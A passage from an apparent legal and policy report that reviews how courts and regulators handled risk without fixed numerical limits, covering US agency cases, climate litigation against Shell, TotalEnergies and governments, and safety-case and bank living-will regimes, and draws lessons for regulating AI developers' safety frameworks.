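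Bork left the EPA to judge which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", and imposed no method. The agency still proposed four alternative numerical values for an acceptable risk from benzene (Travis 1988). In 1989 it adopted a presumption that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person is acceptable.

Industry groups later argued that the lack of a number could make a statute unconstitutional. Only Congress can legislate, so a statute that gives power to an agency must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In 1997 the EPA tightened its air standards for ozone and fine particles under a section that requires standards "requisite to protect the public health". The D.C. Circuit objected that the agency had not explained "how much is too much". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc*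 (2001). Justice Scalia wrote that "requisite" means sufficient but no more than necessary, and that Congress need not supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. The EPA could not consider cost in setting these standards, and proof that it had secretly done so would be a ground for cancelling them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court similarly rejected an argument that Congress had to set a numerical cap on charges that fund telephone subsidies.

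| | Benzene (1980) | Vinyl chloride (1987) | Ozone and particles (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency had to find | Existing exposure poses a significant risk | A level of emissions with an acceptable risk to health | A level that protects health and is no stricter than necessary |
| Role of cost | Left open | Only after deciding what is safe | None |
| Did the court demand a numerical limit? | No, but the agency had to quantify the risk enough to call it significant | No | No |

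OSHA and the EPA lost for much the same reason. Because no level was known to be safe, each set its limit as low as was feasible, without judging the risk it was regulating or the risk that would remain. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it approved a framework just because the developer used the best safeguards available.

The statute's wording also determines what the regulator has to show. An AI regulator with a statute like OSHA's would need evidence of significant risk before it could demand stronger safeguards. That evidence would be hard to get for dangers that have never materialised, so the lack of it would favour the developer. Under a statute like the old Clean Air Act, the regulator would have to find the remaining risk acceptable before it could stop tightening safeguards, so thin evidence would favour the public.

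Courts still require agencies to give reasons when Congress supplies a figure. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), as summarised by Justia, Congress had told the EPA to presume an extra tenfold safety factor for children when assessing a pesticide. The agency left the factor out of some assessments without explaining why, and the court cancelled part of its order.

### When judges defer to a forecast

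Nuclear waste is an extreme case of uncertain science, because nobody can observe what a repository will do over thousands of years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain wastes would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent repository existed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice O'Connor (1983) upheld the assumption for a unanimous Court. She wrote that a court must "generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, it helped that the NRC had estimated the risks conservatively and disclosed the research showing uncertainty.

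In 2012 the same regulator lost in the D.C. Circuit despite judicial deference. The NRC had concluded that a permanent repository would be available when necessary, and that until then plants could store spent fuel safely for 60 years after their licences expired. Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged these conclusions. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) found that the NRC had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, despite decades of failed attempts. It had also dismissed future leaks from storage pools largely because past leaks had done little harm, and dismissed fires because they were unlikely, without examining how bad one would be.

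The court cancelled the decision and the rule based on it. The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it redid the analysis, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new version. Both disputes arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to choose the safest option. The 2012 ruling therefore did not mean that the pools were dangerous.

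In 1983 the NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and compensated with cautious assumptions elsewhere. In 2012 it had not considered what would happen if no permanent repository for nuclear waste were ever built, and it had estimated the probability of fires in spent-fuel pools without examining their consequences. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a fire may be a small or a large risk, depending on whether the fire would injure ten people or make a region uninhabitable.

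The same distinction would apply to an AI regulator. Suppose it were reviewing a filter meant to block weapons advice, and the filter had withstood 60 independent attacks. If the regulator wrote that the tests support an attack success rate below about 5%, and explained why it would tolerate 5%, a court would probably defer. If it accepted the developer's claim of under 1%, a judge could see without AI expertise that the tests don't support it.

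### The rulings of 2024 and 2025

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* ruling, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide what a statute means, but they review an agency's findings of fact and policy judgements as they did before. The Court also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then decide how far that discretion extends and check that the agency reasoned properly within it. A statute that told AI developers to keep risk "reasonable" would probably still let the regulator decide, within limits, how much risk is too much. But a judge would decide, without deferring to the regulator, whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally.

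*Ohio v. EPA*, decided a day earlier, shows how demanding *State Farm* review can be. The EPA's plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state lines covered 23 states, but separate court rulings soon removed 12 of them. Commenters had asked whether the required measures would still make sense if fewer states took part. Five justices thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer, and they suspended the plan while the litigation continued. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that nobody had raised the objection clearly and that the EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states.

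A year later, the Supreme Court was much more lenient with an agency in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah, after an environmental study of about 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit held that the study needed more analysis of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of such studies. Even if a study is flawed, courts need not overturn the approval unless there is reason to think a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

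*Seven County* interprets the environmental statute, so *State Farm* still applies to safety rules. It would make the 2012 nuclear waste case harder for the challengers to win today, especially on their complaints that the analysis wasn't deep enough. A court might still rule against the NRC for failing to consider the consequences of a fire, because that was part of the question the NRC had set out to answer.

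### An agency has to act first

None of these cases gives anyone a claim against an AI developer. White's opinion barred NHTSA from dropping a safeguard without explanation, but the Administrative Procedure Act applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't stop a company from doing the same. State law governs state agencies and often has a similar test. A private framework comes under this kind of review only when an agency has approved, rejected or failed to deal with it, and the court then examines the agency's reasons.

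A developer whose framework is rejected can easily show that it has lost something, as could the makers of flavoured vaping liquids in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). They had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their products were "appropriate for the protection of the public health", another standard without a figure. When the agency refused to authorise the products, the makers complained that it had changed its demands for evidence. The Supreme Court mostly sided with the FDA. In a related case that year, it also allowed shops that wanted to sell a rejected vaping product to sue. A business that had planned to build on a blocked AI model might try to sue too, but the shops' right to sue came from the wording of the tobacco statute.

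Outsiders who think an approval was too lenient have a harder time challenging it in court. They need standing, which means a concrete injury that the approval caused and a court could remedy. Insurers have a financial interest in car safety, and an insurer that covers cyberattacks might have a similar one in AI. Campaign groups usually have to sue on behalf of members who face an injury of their own. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed the abortion pill mifepristone lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used it.

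When the injury is only a future risk, the D.C. Circuit asks whether the agency's decision substantially raised that risk. In a 2006 case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the Natural Resources Defense Council cited an estimate that the agency's decision created a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. That meant two to four cases among its nearly half a million members, and the court let the group sue. Nobody can produce a comparable estimate for a catastrophic AI accident. A court might therefore refuse to hear a challenge to an AI approval, even if it would have found the approval badly reasoned.

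Some statutes also restrict who may sue. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a local landowner could not challenge a licence to store spent fuel, because they had never become formal parties to the licensing proceeding. In the vinyl chloride case, however, Bork let NRDC sue even though it had skipped the EPA's public comment process, because another group had made the same argument there.

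An agency is hardest to challenge when it ignores a framework. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), they can compel an agency to act only where the law requires it to take a specific step. If a statute said a regulator "may" examine frameworks, outsiders could do little if it examined none. If the statute said the regulator must approve or reject each framework within 90 days, a court could order the regulator to decide, but could not dictate the decision.

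A formal refusal is easier to challenge than silence. After seven years of waiting, the EPA's decision to withdraw its tighter vinyl chloride limits gave NRDC something to contest. But the decision must be final, which the U.S. Supreme Court in *Whitman* took to mean the agency's last word on the matter. Outsiders probably can't challenge an official's informal assurance to a developer that its framework looks sound.

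## What do the climate cases show about duties without an agreed figure?

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists can estimate how fast global emissions must fall to meet those goals, but no treaty sets the share of the cuts that each country or company must make. A judge deciding whether a defendant is doing too little therefore has no agreed figure for how much that defendant must cut.

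Judges have dealt with the lack of an agreed figure in three ways. Some set a figure themselves. Others made the defendant produce and justify a figure or a fuller plan. In the best-known case, an appeal court held that the oil company Shell had a duty to cut its emissions but did not order it to do anything.

### The 45% order against Shell

Dutch judges had set a figure in an earlier case, which the environmental foundation Urgenda won against the state. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Scientists had put the necessary cut for developed countries at 25% to 40%, and the judges chose the bottom of that range. They also held it against the government that it had once planned a 30% cut and never properly explained why a smaller one would be enough.

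The environmental group Milieudefensie and several others then tried the same approach against a company, Shell. Dutch law requires everyone, including companies, to meet an unwritten standard of care, which Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) traces to Article 6:162 of the Civil Code. Judges can use this standard to forbid a threatened wrong, whereas American negligence suits mostly seek money after an injury. On 26 May 2021, the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's CO2 emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030, according to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024).

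The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys (scopes 1 and 2), as well as scope 3 emissions, which come mostly from customers burning Shell's products. The 45% figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body. In its scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, global net emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, with the middle half of the scenarios ranging from 40% to 60%. Milieudefensie argued that, since nobody had agreed how to share out the cut, the total was sure to be reached only if every company cut its emissions by the same percentage.

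The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in its *Judgment of 12 November 2024* (2024), but agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions. It held that companies have this duty if they contribute heavily to climate change and have the power to help limit it, even where no regulation requires it. Shell argued that only legislators could demand such cuts. The court disagreed because no legislature had said that complying with existing climate law was enough.

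Milieudefensie still lost. The judges saw no threatened breach in the emissions from Shell's own operations and purchased energy, which Milieudefensie put at about 5% of Shell's total. Shell already planned to cut these emissions to 50% below their 2016 level by 2030, and it had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. Milieudefensie accepted that the 2030 target was equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019. Shell had weakened targets before, but the judges didn't think that alone made it likely to miss this one.

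The judges thought a world average was too general to apply to the emissions of one company's customers. Suppose a power station switches from coal to Shell's gas, and its emissions fall from 100 tonnes a day to 50. The world's emissions fall by 50 tonnes a day, but Shell's scope 3 emissions rise by 50. Shell sells no coal, and many of its customers are in transport and heating, where alternatives to fossil fuels take longer to introduce. The average would fit Shell only if its products and customers resembled the world's. Shell gave evidence that they did not, and Milieudefensie had not contested it.

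The judges then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, but the experts' estimates differed. By Milieudefensie's own recalculation, the estimated cuts needed by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. Some sources measured production and others emissions from burning the fuels. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy forecasts, estimated the cuts at 35% for oil and 18% for gas in 2021, and at 28% and 23% two years later. The judges refused to turn any of those forecasts into a binding rule for one company.

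Milieudefensie invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The judges replied that the principle deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an activity. Everyone in court agreed that CO2 emissions are harmful, but it was uncertain which standard Shell had to meet. The judges would not resolve that uncertainty against a private company by inventing a standard.

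The judges gave a further reason for rejecting the claim. About two-thirds of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell resold. Shell could therefore have met a 45% target by giving up roughly two-thirds of its resale business, without producing any less oil or gas itself. Other traders would probably have sold the same fuel. The judges accepted that limiting production may reduce emissions, but Milieudefensie hadn't shown that limiting one company's sales would.

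### Could the court have ordered a minimum?

In the Urgenda case, disagreement among scientists did not stop the courts from ordering a cut, because every figure in the range was at least 25%. In its case against Shell, Milieudefensie asked for a 25% cut as a last fallback, and every estimate in its recalculated table was higher. If those estimates were right, the judges could have ordered 25% without choosing between the experts. The same reasoning applies when a developer's estimated risk exceeds every limit that anyone seriously defends.

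But the evidence for such a minimum was weaker than it looked. Shell disputed the recalculation, the IEA's latest figure for gas was only 23%, and Shell cited European Union policies under which oil would fall by just 12%. A minimum for oil alone might have been defensible, but the objection about resale would still have applied.

Milieudefensie has taken the point about the range to the Dutch Supreme Court. Its lawyer, Roger Cox, argues that the appeal judges should have treated the different scientific options as a reasonable range and found Shell's percentage within it (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*). The Supreme Court, which heard the parties on 22 May 2026, will carry out a reasons review of the appeal ruling without considering new evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it will check whether the appeal judges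 applied the law correctly and explained their factual findings adequately and intelligibly.

The Advocate General, who advises the court, will give an opinion before it rules. The opinion is expected by the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027, according to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), but the ruling could come as late as the third quarter of that year, according to Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). If Milieudefensie wins, the Supreme Court may send the case to another appeal court, so there might still be no percentage for some time.

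### Would a claim about Shell's reasons have done better?

Milieudefensie asked the court to order an outcome, so it needed a figure. It could instead have asked the court to find that Shell had not justified its plans, and the appeal judgment contains much of the material for that claim.

Shell intended to keep oil production steady until 2030 and to expand sales of liquefied natural gas by 20% to 30%. It expected to invest about $40 billion in oil and gas production between 2023 and 2025 and another $60 billion by 2030, with more than half going to fields that were not yet producing. Such investments can prolong the use of fossil fuels, because once a company has paid for a field and its pipelines, it is cheap to keep using them. Shell did not dispute this possibility. The Hague Court of Appeal thought oil companies could reasonably be expected to consider this effect when they invest,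 and said that Shell's plans "may be at odds" with its duty. But the court did not decide whether they were, because Milieudefensie had asked only for percentage cuts in emissions.

A claim that Shell had failed to weigh this effect would not have needed an agreed percentage, but it would have met other difficulties. The unwritten standard of care requires companies to act carefully, and it isn't obvious that they must also give anyone their reasons. The judges also required the claimants to show that an order would help to protect people from climate change, and a better explanation from Shell would not by itself reduce emissions. Milieudefensie would probably have got further with such a claim, but perhaps Shell would only have had to produce a longer document.

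In its second case against Shell, filed in April 2026, Milieudefensie takes up the question the appeal judges left open. It wants Shell to stop developing new oil and gas fields and to reduce its emissions step by step between 2030 and 2050. Milieudefensie is again demanding an outcome, although a court could at least order a halt to new fields without choosing a percentage.

A French case against another oil company better shows how a claim about reasons might work. Since 2017, large French companies have had to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that identifies serious risks to human rights, health and the environment from their activities and sets out reasonable measures to prevent them. The statute contains no emissions target. Four environmental and anti-corruption groups and the City of Paris argued that TotalEnergies' plan was inadequate. According to the Paris Court of Justice's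 *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), their demands included cutting gas by 25% and oil by 37% from 2010 levels by 2030. TotalEnergies answered that the statute did not cover climate change, and that judges could at most check whether the plan was complete, not dictate its content.

The judges largely accepted the limit on their role but found the plan incomplete. It covered emissions from TotalEnergies' operations and purchased energy, and left out those from customers burning its fuel. The omitted emissions came to 335 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, according to *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (Boursorama, 2026). The judges reasoned that anyone who extracts, refines and sells a barrel of oil makes its burning inevitable, so those emissions belong in the company's map of risks. They gave TotalEnergies six months to add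 the missing emissions and measures to address them, according to the court's summary, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026).

The judges refused to impose the production cuts or any other target. The statute lets them check that a plan contains reasonable, concrete and coherent measures suited to the risks it identifies, and that the company carries them out, but it doesn't let them make the company's decisions for it. They postponed their assessment of the measures until the plan is complete, and the case returns to them on 21 January 2027.

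So far, the claimants have won only on an omission, the most basic defect a reasons reviewer can find. A harder test will come if TotalEnergies adds the emissions but proposes weak measures, because the judges will then have to explain what makes a measure unsuitable without saying how large a cut would be enough. They may not reach that question. *France : TotalEnergies fait appel du jugement sur le devoir de vigilance climatique* (Njeh, 2026) reports that the company announced an appeal on 27 July, arguing that the law does not cover what its customers do. The order applies in the meantime.

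Milieudefensie now cites the French ruling in its case against Shell. In Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Milieudefensie researcher Maaike Baan points out that the Paris judges rejected the argument that an oil company has no influence over its customers' emissions. That supports the claim that Shell has a duty, which the appeal judges had already accepted, but the French ruling is more useful to Shell on the percentage reduction.

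### A court tells Switzerland to do its own sums

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided a claim by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. The association relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The Convention has no provision on climate change, so the judges had to work out what a state must do to protect people from it.

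They gave Switzerland wide freedom to choose its policies, but much less freedom over whether to commit itself to adequate goals. To decide whether a state has stayed within those bounds, the court asks whether it has:

- set a date for carbon neutrality, and a carbon budget (the total it may still emit until then) or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions, in line with its national or global commitments;
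- set intermediate targets and pathways that could in principle meet the overall goal in time;
- provided evidence of whether it is meeting those targets;
- kept the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- acted in good time, and consistently, in making and applying its laws.

The judges assess these points together, so a state that fails on one doesn't automatically violate the Convention. Switzerland did badly on several. It had missed its 2020 target, its legislation had a gap after voters rejected a new climate law in 2021, and it had never quantified how much it could still emit. The Swiss government argued that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget and that its existing targets served much the same purpose. According to one estimate before the court, Switzerland would use up an equal per-person share of the world's remaining carbon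 budget by around 2034, even with its planned cuts. Without a figure of its own, the government could not show that this estimate was wrong or that its targets were enough.

The judges did not adopt the estimate as a limit. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that they found "critical gaps" in Swiss law, including the lack of national emissions limits quantified "through a carbon budget or otherwise". They left Switzerland to choose how to fill those gaps. The Committee of Ministers, through which the Council of Europe's member governments oversee compliance with the court's judgments, supervises that process.

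Both chambers of Switzerland's parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. In its report to the Committee that October, the government argued that the judgment did not require a carbon budget and repeated that no internationally recognised method existed, according to e-mc2.gr's *Switzerland told it must do better on climate*. The Committee acknowledged that a revised CO2 law, with goals up to 2030, had closed some of the gaps, but asked how Switzerland had quantified its limits.

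According to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025), the Committee in September 2025 stopped pressing for a budget tied to 1.5°C and invited Switzerland to set up a national body to monitor the country's progress. The association accepts that such a body could be useful if it had a mandate to revise Swiss policy to fit the remaining global budget. Climate Litigation Network and Greenpeace International (2025) had urged the Committee to insist on a quantified budget and on the scientific basis for Swiss policy. Nearly a year and a half after the judgment, Switzerland had filled part of the gap in its legislation but had not calculated the budget its critics most wanted.

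### English and Irish plans with missing steps

The English judges had an easier task, because Parliament had supplied the figures. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires net zero emissions by 2050 and a series of legally binding five-year carbon budgets. The sixth allows 965 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent between 2033 and 2037. The responsible minister must prepare policies that, in the minister's view, will enable the country to meet the budgets, and must report on them to Parliament.

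The government published its Net Zero Strategy in October 2021. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the reductions needed for the sixth budget. Three campaign groups, Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project, challenged the strategy, and Mr Justice Holgate ruled in their favour in July 2022. The minister who approved the strategy had not seen how much each policy was supposed to contribute to the 95%, or how the government would make up the other 5%, so he could not properly judge whether the plan would work. The published strategy also left out the information that Parliament and the public needed to judge it, including the shortfall itself.

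Holgate did not require the calculated savings to add up to 100%. A minister may rely on judgement for policies whose effects nobody can yet quantify, provided he knows how large the gap is and has a reason to think it will close. Holgate left the strategy in place and ordered the government to present a new report to Parliament by the end of March 2023.

That report, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, gave the expected savings from individual policies, which together came to 97% of the reductions needed for the sixth budget. The same groups challenged it. In May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon found that the minister had approved the plan on the assumption that every policy would achieve all of its expected savings, although the evidence did not support this. The minister had also received too little information about the risk that particular policies would fall short. If each policy delivered only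 90% of its expected savings, for example, the total would be about 87% of the reductions needed.

Sheldon did not need to decide how much delivery risk is acceptable, because the minister had assumed there was none and so could not have weighed it. The government had to produce another plan within a year, a deadline later extended to October 2025. By then a new government was in office, and it built its Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan around its own policies, such as clean electricity by 2030. The English litigation therefore led to two replacement plans in three years. The figures in at least the first were much easier for outsiders to check.

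The Irish government had left out far more. A 2015 statute set the goal of a low-carbon, climate-resilient economy by 2050 and required the government to publish a plan specifying how it proposed to get there. The National Mitigation Plan of 2017 had some detail for the first few years, but for the later decades it contained mostly commitments to further research. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, lost its challenge to the plan in the High Court but won unanimously in the Supreme Court in July 2020. Chief Justice Clarke held that a plan had to cover the whole period to 2050 in enough detail for a reasonable and interested member of the public to judge whether it was realistic, and that this one fell well short. He accepted that the later years would be less detailed, because technology and knowledge would change.

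The Supreme Court quashed the plan but did not set a figure for the next one. The Irish parliament set one in 2021, when it amended the statute to provide for five-year carbon budgets and a 51% cut in emissions between 2018 and 2030. A new Climate Action Plan followed later that year.

Clarke rejected the group's separate argument that the plan violated constitutional and human rights. The group was legally a company, so it could not rely on rights to life and bodily integrity that it did not itself have. It won on the narrower and more useful ground that a plan too vague to check does not satisfy a statute requiring the plan to specify something.

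### How much of this applies to AI?

In England and Ireland, the judges could compare each plan with a goal the legislature had set. The 95% in the Net Zero Strategy was a problem because the statute required 100%. An AI developer has no comparable total to reach, so a court could apply the same method only to the developer's own claims, for instance by asking whether a claimed success rate depends on every safeguard working perfectly.

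Climate targets are also easier to calculate and to check later. Governments can add up the tonnes of emissions each policy saves and compare the total with measured emissions every year. The effects of AI safeguards have no common unit, and no yearly measurement would show whether a developer's estimate of a small risk was right.

Most of the defendants who had to produce better plans were states, which have duties to protect their populations and are run by ministers who answer to parliaments. An executive who approves a model's release after seeing only a combined figure for all its safeguards is in much the same position as the minister was in 2021. But English public law requires ministers, not executives, to inform themselves properly. Of the defendants, TotalEnergies most resembles an AI developer, because it is a private company with a statutory duty to publish and carry out a plan.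 The wording of that statute let the judges examine the company's measures, a power they would not have under a law requiring only publication.

An AI developer could borrow Shell's argument and say that a court order would achieve nothing because users would turn to a rival's model. The Hague judges accepted that argument for fuel that Shell bought and resold. But a developer makes its own models, which is closer to producing oil than to trading it, and a rival can replace a withheld model only if it has an equally capable one. The argument would be strongest for an ordinary model with many competitors and weakest for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold, where an order would matter most.

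The Swiss government's objection that no recognised method exists would be much stronger for AI. If a court followed the Swiss case and ordered a developer to set its own limit and justify it, the developer could therefore choose almost any figure, and nobody could show that it had missed it. A judge would learn more by asking for a limit that outsiders can test, such as the share of attacks that get past a filter, and for the developer's reasons for thinking that this share is low enough.

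## How have safety and banking regulators rejected companies' risk plans?

In some industries, a company has to justify its own safety arrangements, and a court or regulator can reject the justification. British employers, Australian offshore drillers, large American banks and German nuclear operators all work under such rules. None of the four legal tests specifies how much risk is too much, although regulators have added some figures. Courts or regulators have found companies' justifications inadequate under all four tests, but the consequences have varied widely.

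### The mine owner who had not done the sum

The British test comes from the case of a coal miner named Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway gave way. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

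The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. The Court of Appeal replied in 1949 that only some roadways needed shoring up. The Board had to pay damages because it had never weighed the risk in the roadway at issue against the cost of shoring it up.

Lord Justice Asquith said the Board should have weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. An owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison. The owner must therefore still take a precaution whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

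Suppose a guard on a machine costs £300,000 and has a 10% chance of preventing one death over its lifetime. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the expected benefit is £200,000, and a cost-benefit analysis would reject the guard. Under Asquith's test, the employer probably has to fit it. The courts have never said how many times the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. In the 1980s the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, told the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor that costs of up to three times the benefit could be reasonable for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public. At three times the benefit, the employer would have to spend up to £600,000 on the guard.

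The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same phrase for employers' general duties, and a prosecuted employer must again prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The court in *Edwards* applied the test after a death, but in the most dangerous industries the regulator applies it in advance. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain began requiring operators in its waters to get a safety case accepted before running an installation.

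HSE's published risk figures are decisive only in extreme cases. HSE will normally reject an activity whose risk is above its tolerable limits, whatever a remedy would cost. It rarely asks for more precautions when the yearly chance of death is below about 1 in a million. Between those figures, the employer has to justify the risk. A worker's yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000 is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but an employer who left out a cheap guard has still broken the law.

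The upper limit also fixes a weakness in Asquith's test. Under the test alone, a company that had taken every practicable precaution could continue an activity that was still extremely dangerous.

Critics think the test has a thin legal basis. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that HSE relies on a personal injury claim that is older than the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance. The European Commission argued instead that the phrase let employers off too easily, but it lost a case against Britain on that point in 2007. The test is also hard to apply to AI, because the calculation requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

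### A drilling plan that left people out

Australia's offshore rules use the British test and add another. A company that wants to drill must submit an environment plan to the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). The plan must show that the environmental risks will be as low as reasonably practicable and "of an acceptable level", for which the regulations give no figure. If NOPSEMA is "reasonably satisfied" that the plan meets these and several other criteria, it must accept the plan. If not, it must tell the company which criteria are the problem and let it resubmit the plan. If the plan still falls short, NOPSEMA can refuse it, accept it in part, or accept it with conditions.

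In October 2021 the energy company Santos submitted a plan for up to eight gas wells in the Timor Sea, 138 kilometres north of the Tiwi Islands. NOPSEMA asked for more information twice and accepted the third version in March 2022. Dennis Murphy Tipakalippa, an elder of the islands' Munupi clan, then asked the Federal Court to set the acceptance aside. The regulations required Santos to consult anyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect. Santos had not consulted his clan, which has spiritual ties to the surrounding sea and hunts and gathers food there.

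Santos argued that the islanders' ties to the sea were not "interests" in the legal sense. NOPSEMA had accepted that reading when it assessed the plan, and it supported Santos on appeal. The Federal Court of Australia rejected the reading in *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022). The regulations define the environment to include communities and their culture, and Santos's plan described the islanders' connection to the sea at some length. Justices Kenny and Mortimer held that a regulator is reasonably satisfied only if it forms its view "reasonably, rationally, and on a correct understanding of the law". NOPSEMA's official had misunderstood whom Santos had to consult, and so could not properly be satisfied that Santos had consulted them.

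Santos and NOPSEMA also objected that nobody could comply with a duty to consult every member of a large and uncertain group. The judges answered that consultation is a "real world" activity and that the law requires only what is practicable. Proper notice and well-run meetings might be enough even if some members never took part, but emailing an information pack might not be. AI developers will probably object to open-ended duties in a similar way, and a court could give them the same kind of answer.

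This was a narrow form of review. AUSPUBLAW's *Reasonable satisfaction of consultation* (2023) describes the regulator's satisfaction as a "subjective jurisdictional fact". NOPSEMA's power to accept a plan depends on whether NOPSEMA itself is satisfied, and a court checks whether it reached that view lawfully. The law firm JWS (2022) stressed that the first judge had not found as a fact that Santos failed to consult everyone it should have. The appeal judges said more bluntly that there had been no attempt to consult the Munupi.

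Santos had to stop drilling because it could not continue without an approved plan, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Mining Weekly (2022) reported that the resources minister would direct NOPSEMA to give the industry better guidance on consultation. Santos consulted again, and NOPSEMA accepted a new drilling plan in December 2023, about 15 months after the first ruling.

To the industry, the case showed that a court could overturn an approval over a duty whose limits nobody had explained. People worried about the drilling itself could complain that the court never considered whether its risks were acceptable. The judges quote NOPSEMA's list of the criteria it thought Santos had met. The list omits the "acceptable level" criterion, but the appeal did not concern that omission.

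### Five banks with plans that were "not credible"

American banking law lets regulators penalise a company for a bad plan even when nothing has gone wrong. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires the largest banks to submit "living wills", which are plans for an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, can jointly decide that a plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. The Act does not define credibility with a number.

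On 13 April 2016 the two agencies rejected the plans of five banks: Wells Fargo, JP Morgan Chase, State Street, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon. They gave the banks until 1 October to correct the deficiencies and sent each one a letter listing what it had to do (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The agencies also published guidance for the next round of plans, due in 2017 (Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal, *Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans*, 2016).

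Two other banks avoided the October deadline and its sanctions because the law requires a joint finding by the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Similarly, in 2024 the FDIC found a deficiency in Citigroup's plan, but the Federal Reserve found only a less serious shortcoming, and the milder finding stood.

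Four of the five rejected banks fixed their plans in time. Wells Fargo, the fifth, corrected its deficiency in governance but not its other two. One concerned how it organised its subsidiaries, which affects how easily parts of a failing bank can be sold or closed separately. The other concerned services that subsidiaries share and would still need during a bankruptcy. In December the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary.

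According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), the agencies gave Wells Fargo until 31 March 2017 to submit a better plan. If that plan also failed, they would cap the bank's non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their level of 30 September 2016. After two years they could make it sell parts of the business. CNN (2016) reported that officials said the sanctions were unrelated to the bank's sales scandal. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) reports that the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after Wells Fargo had repaired its plan.

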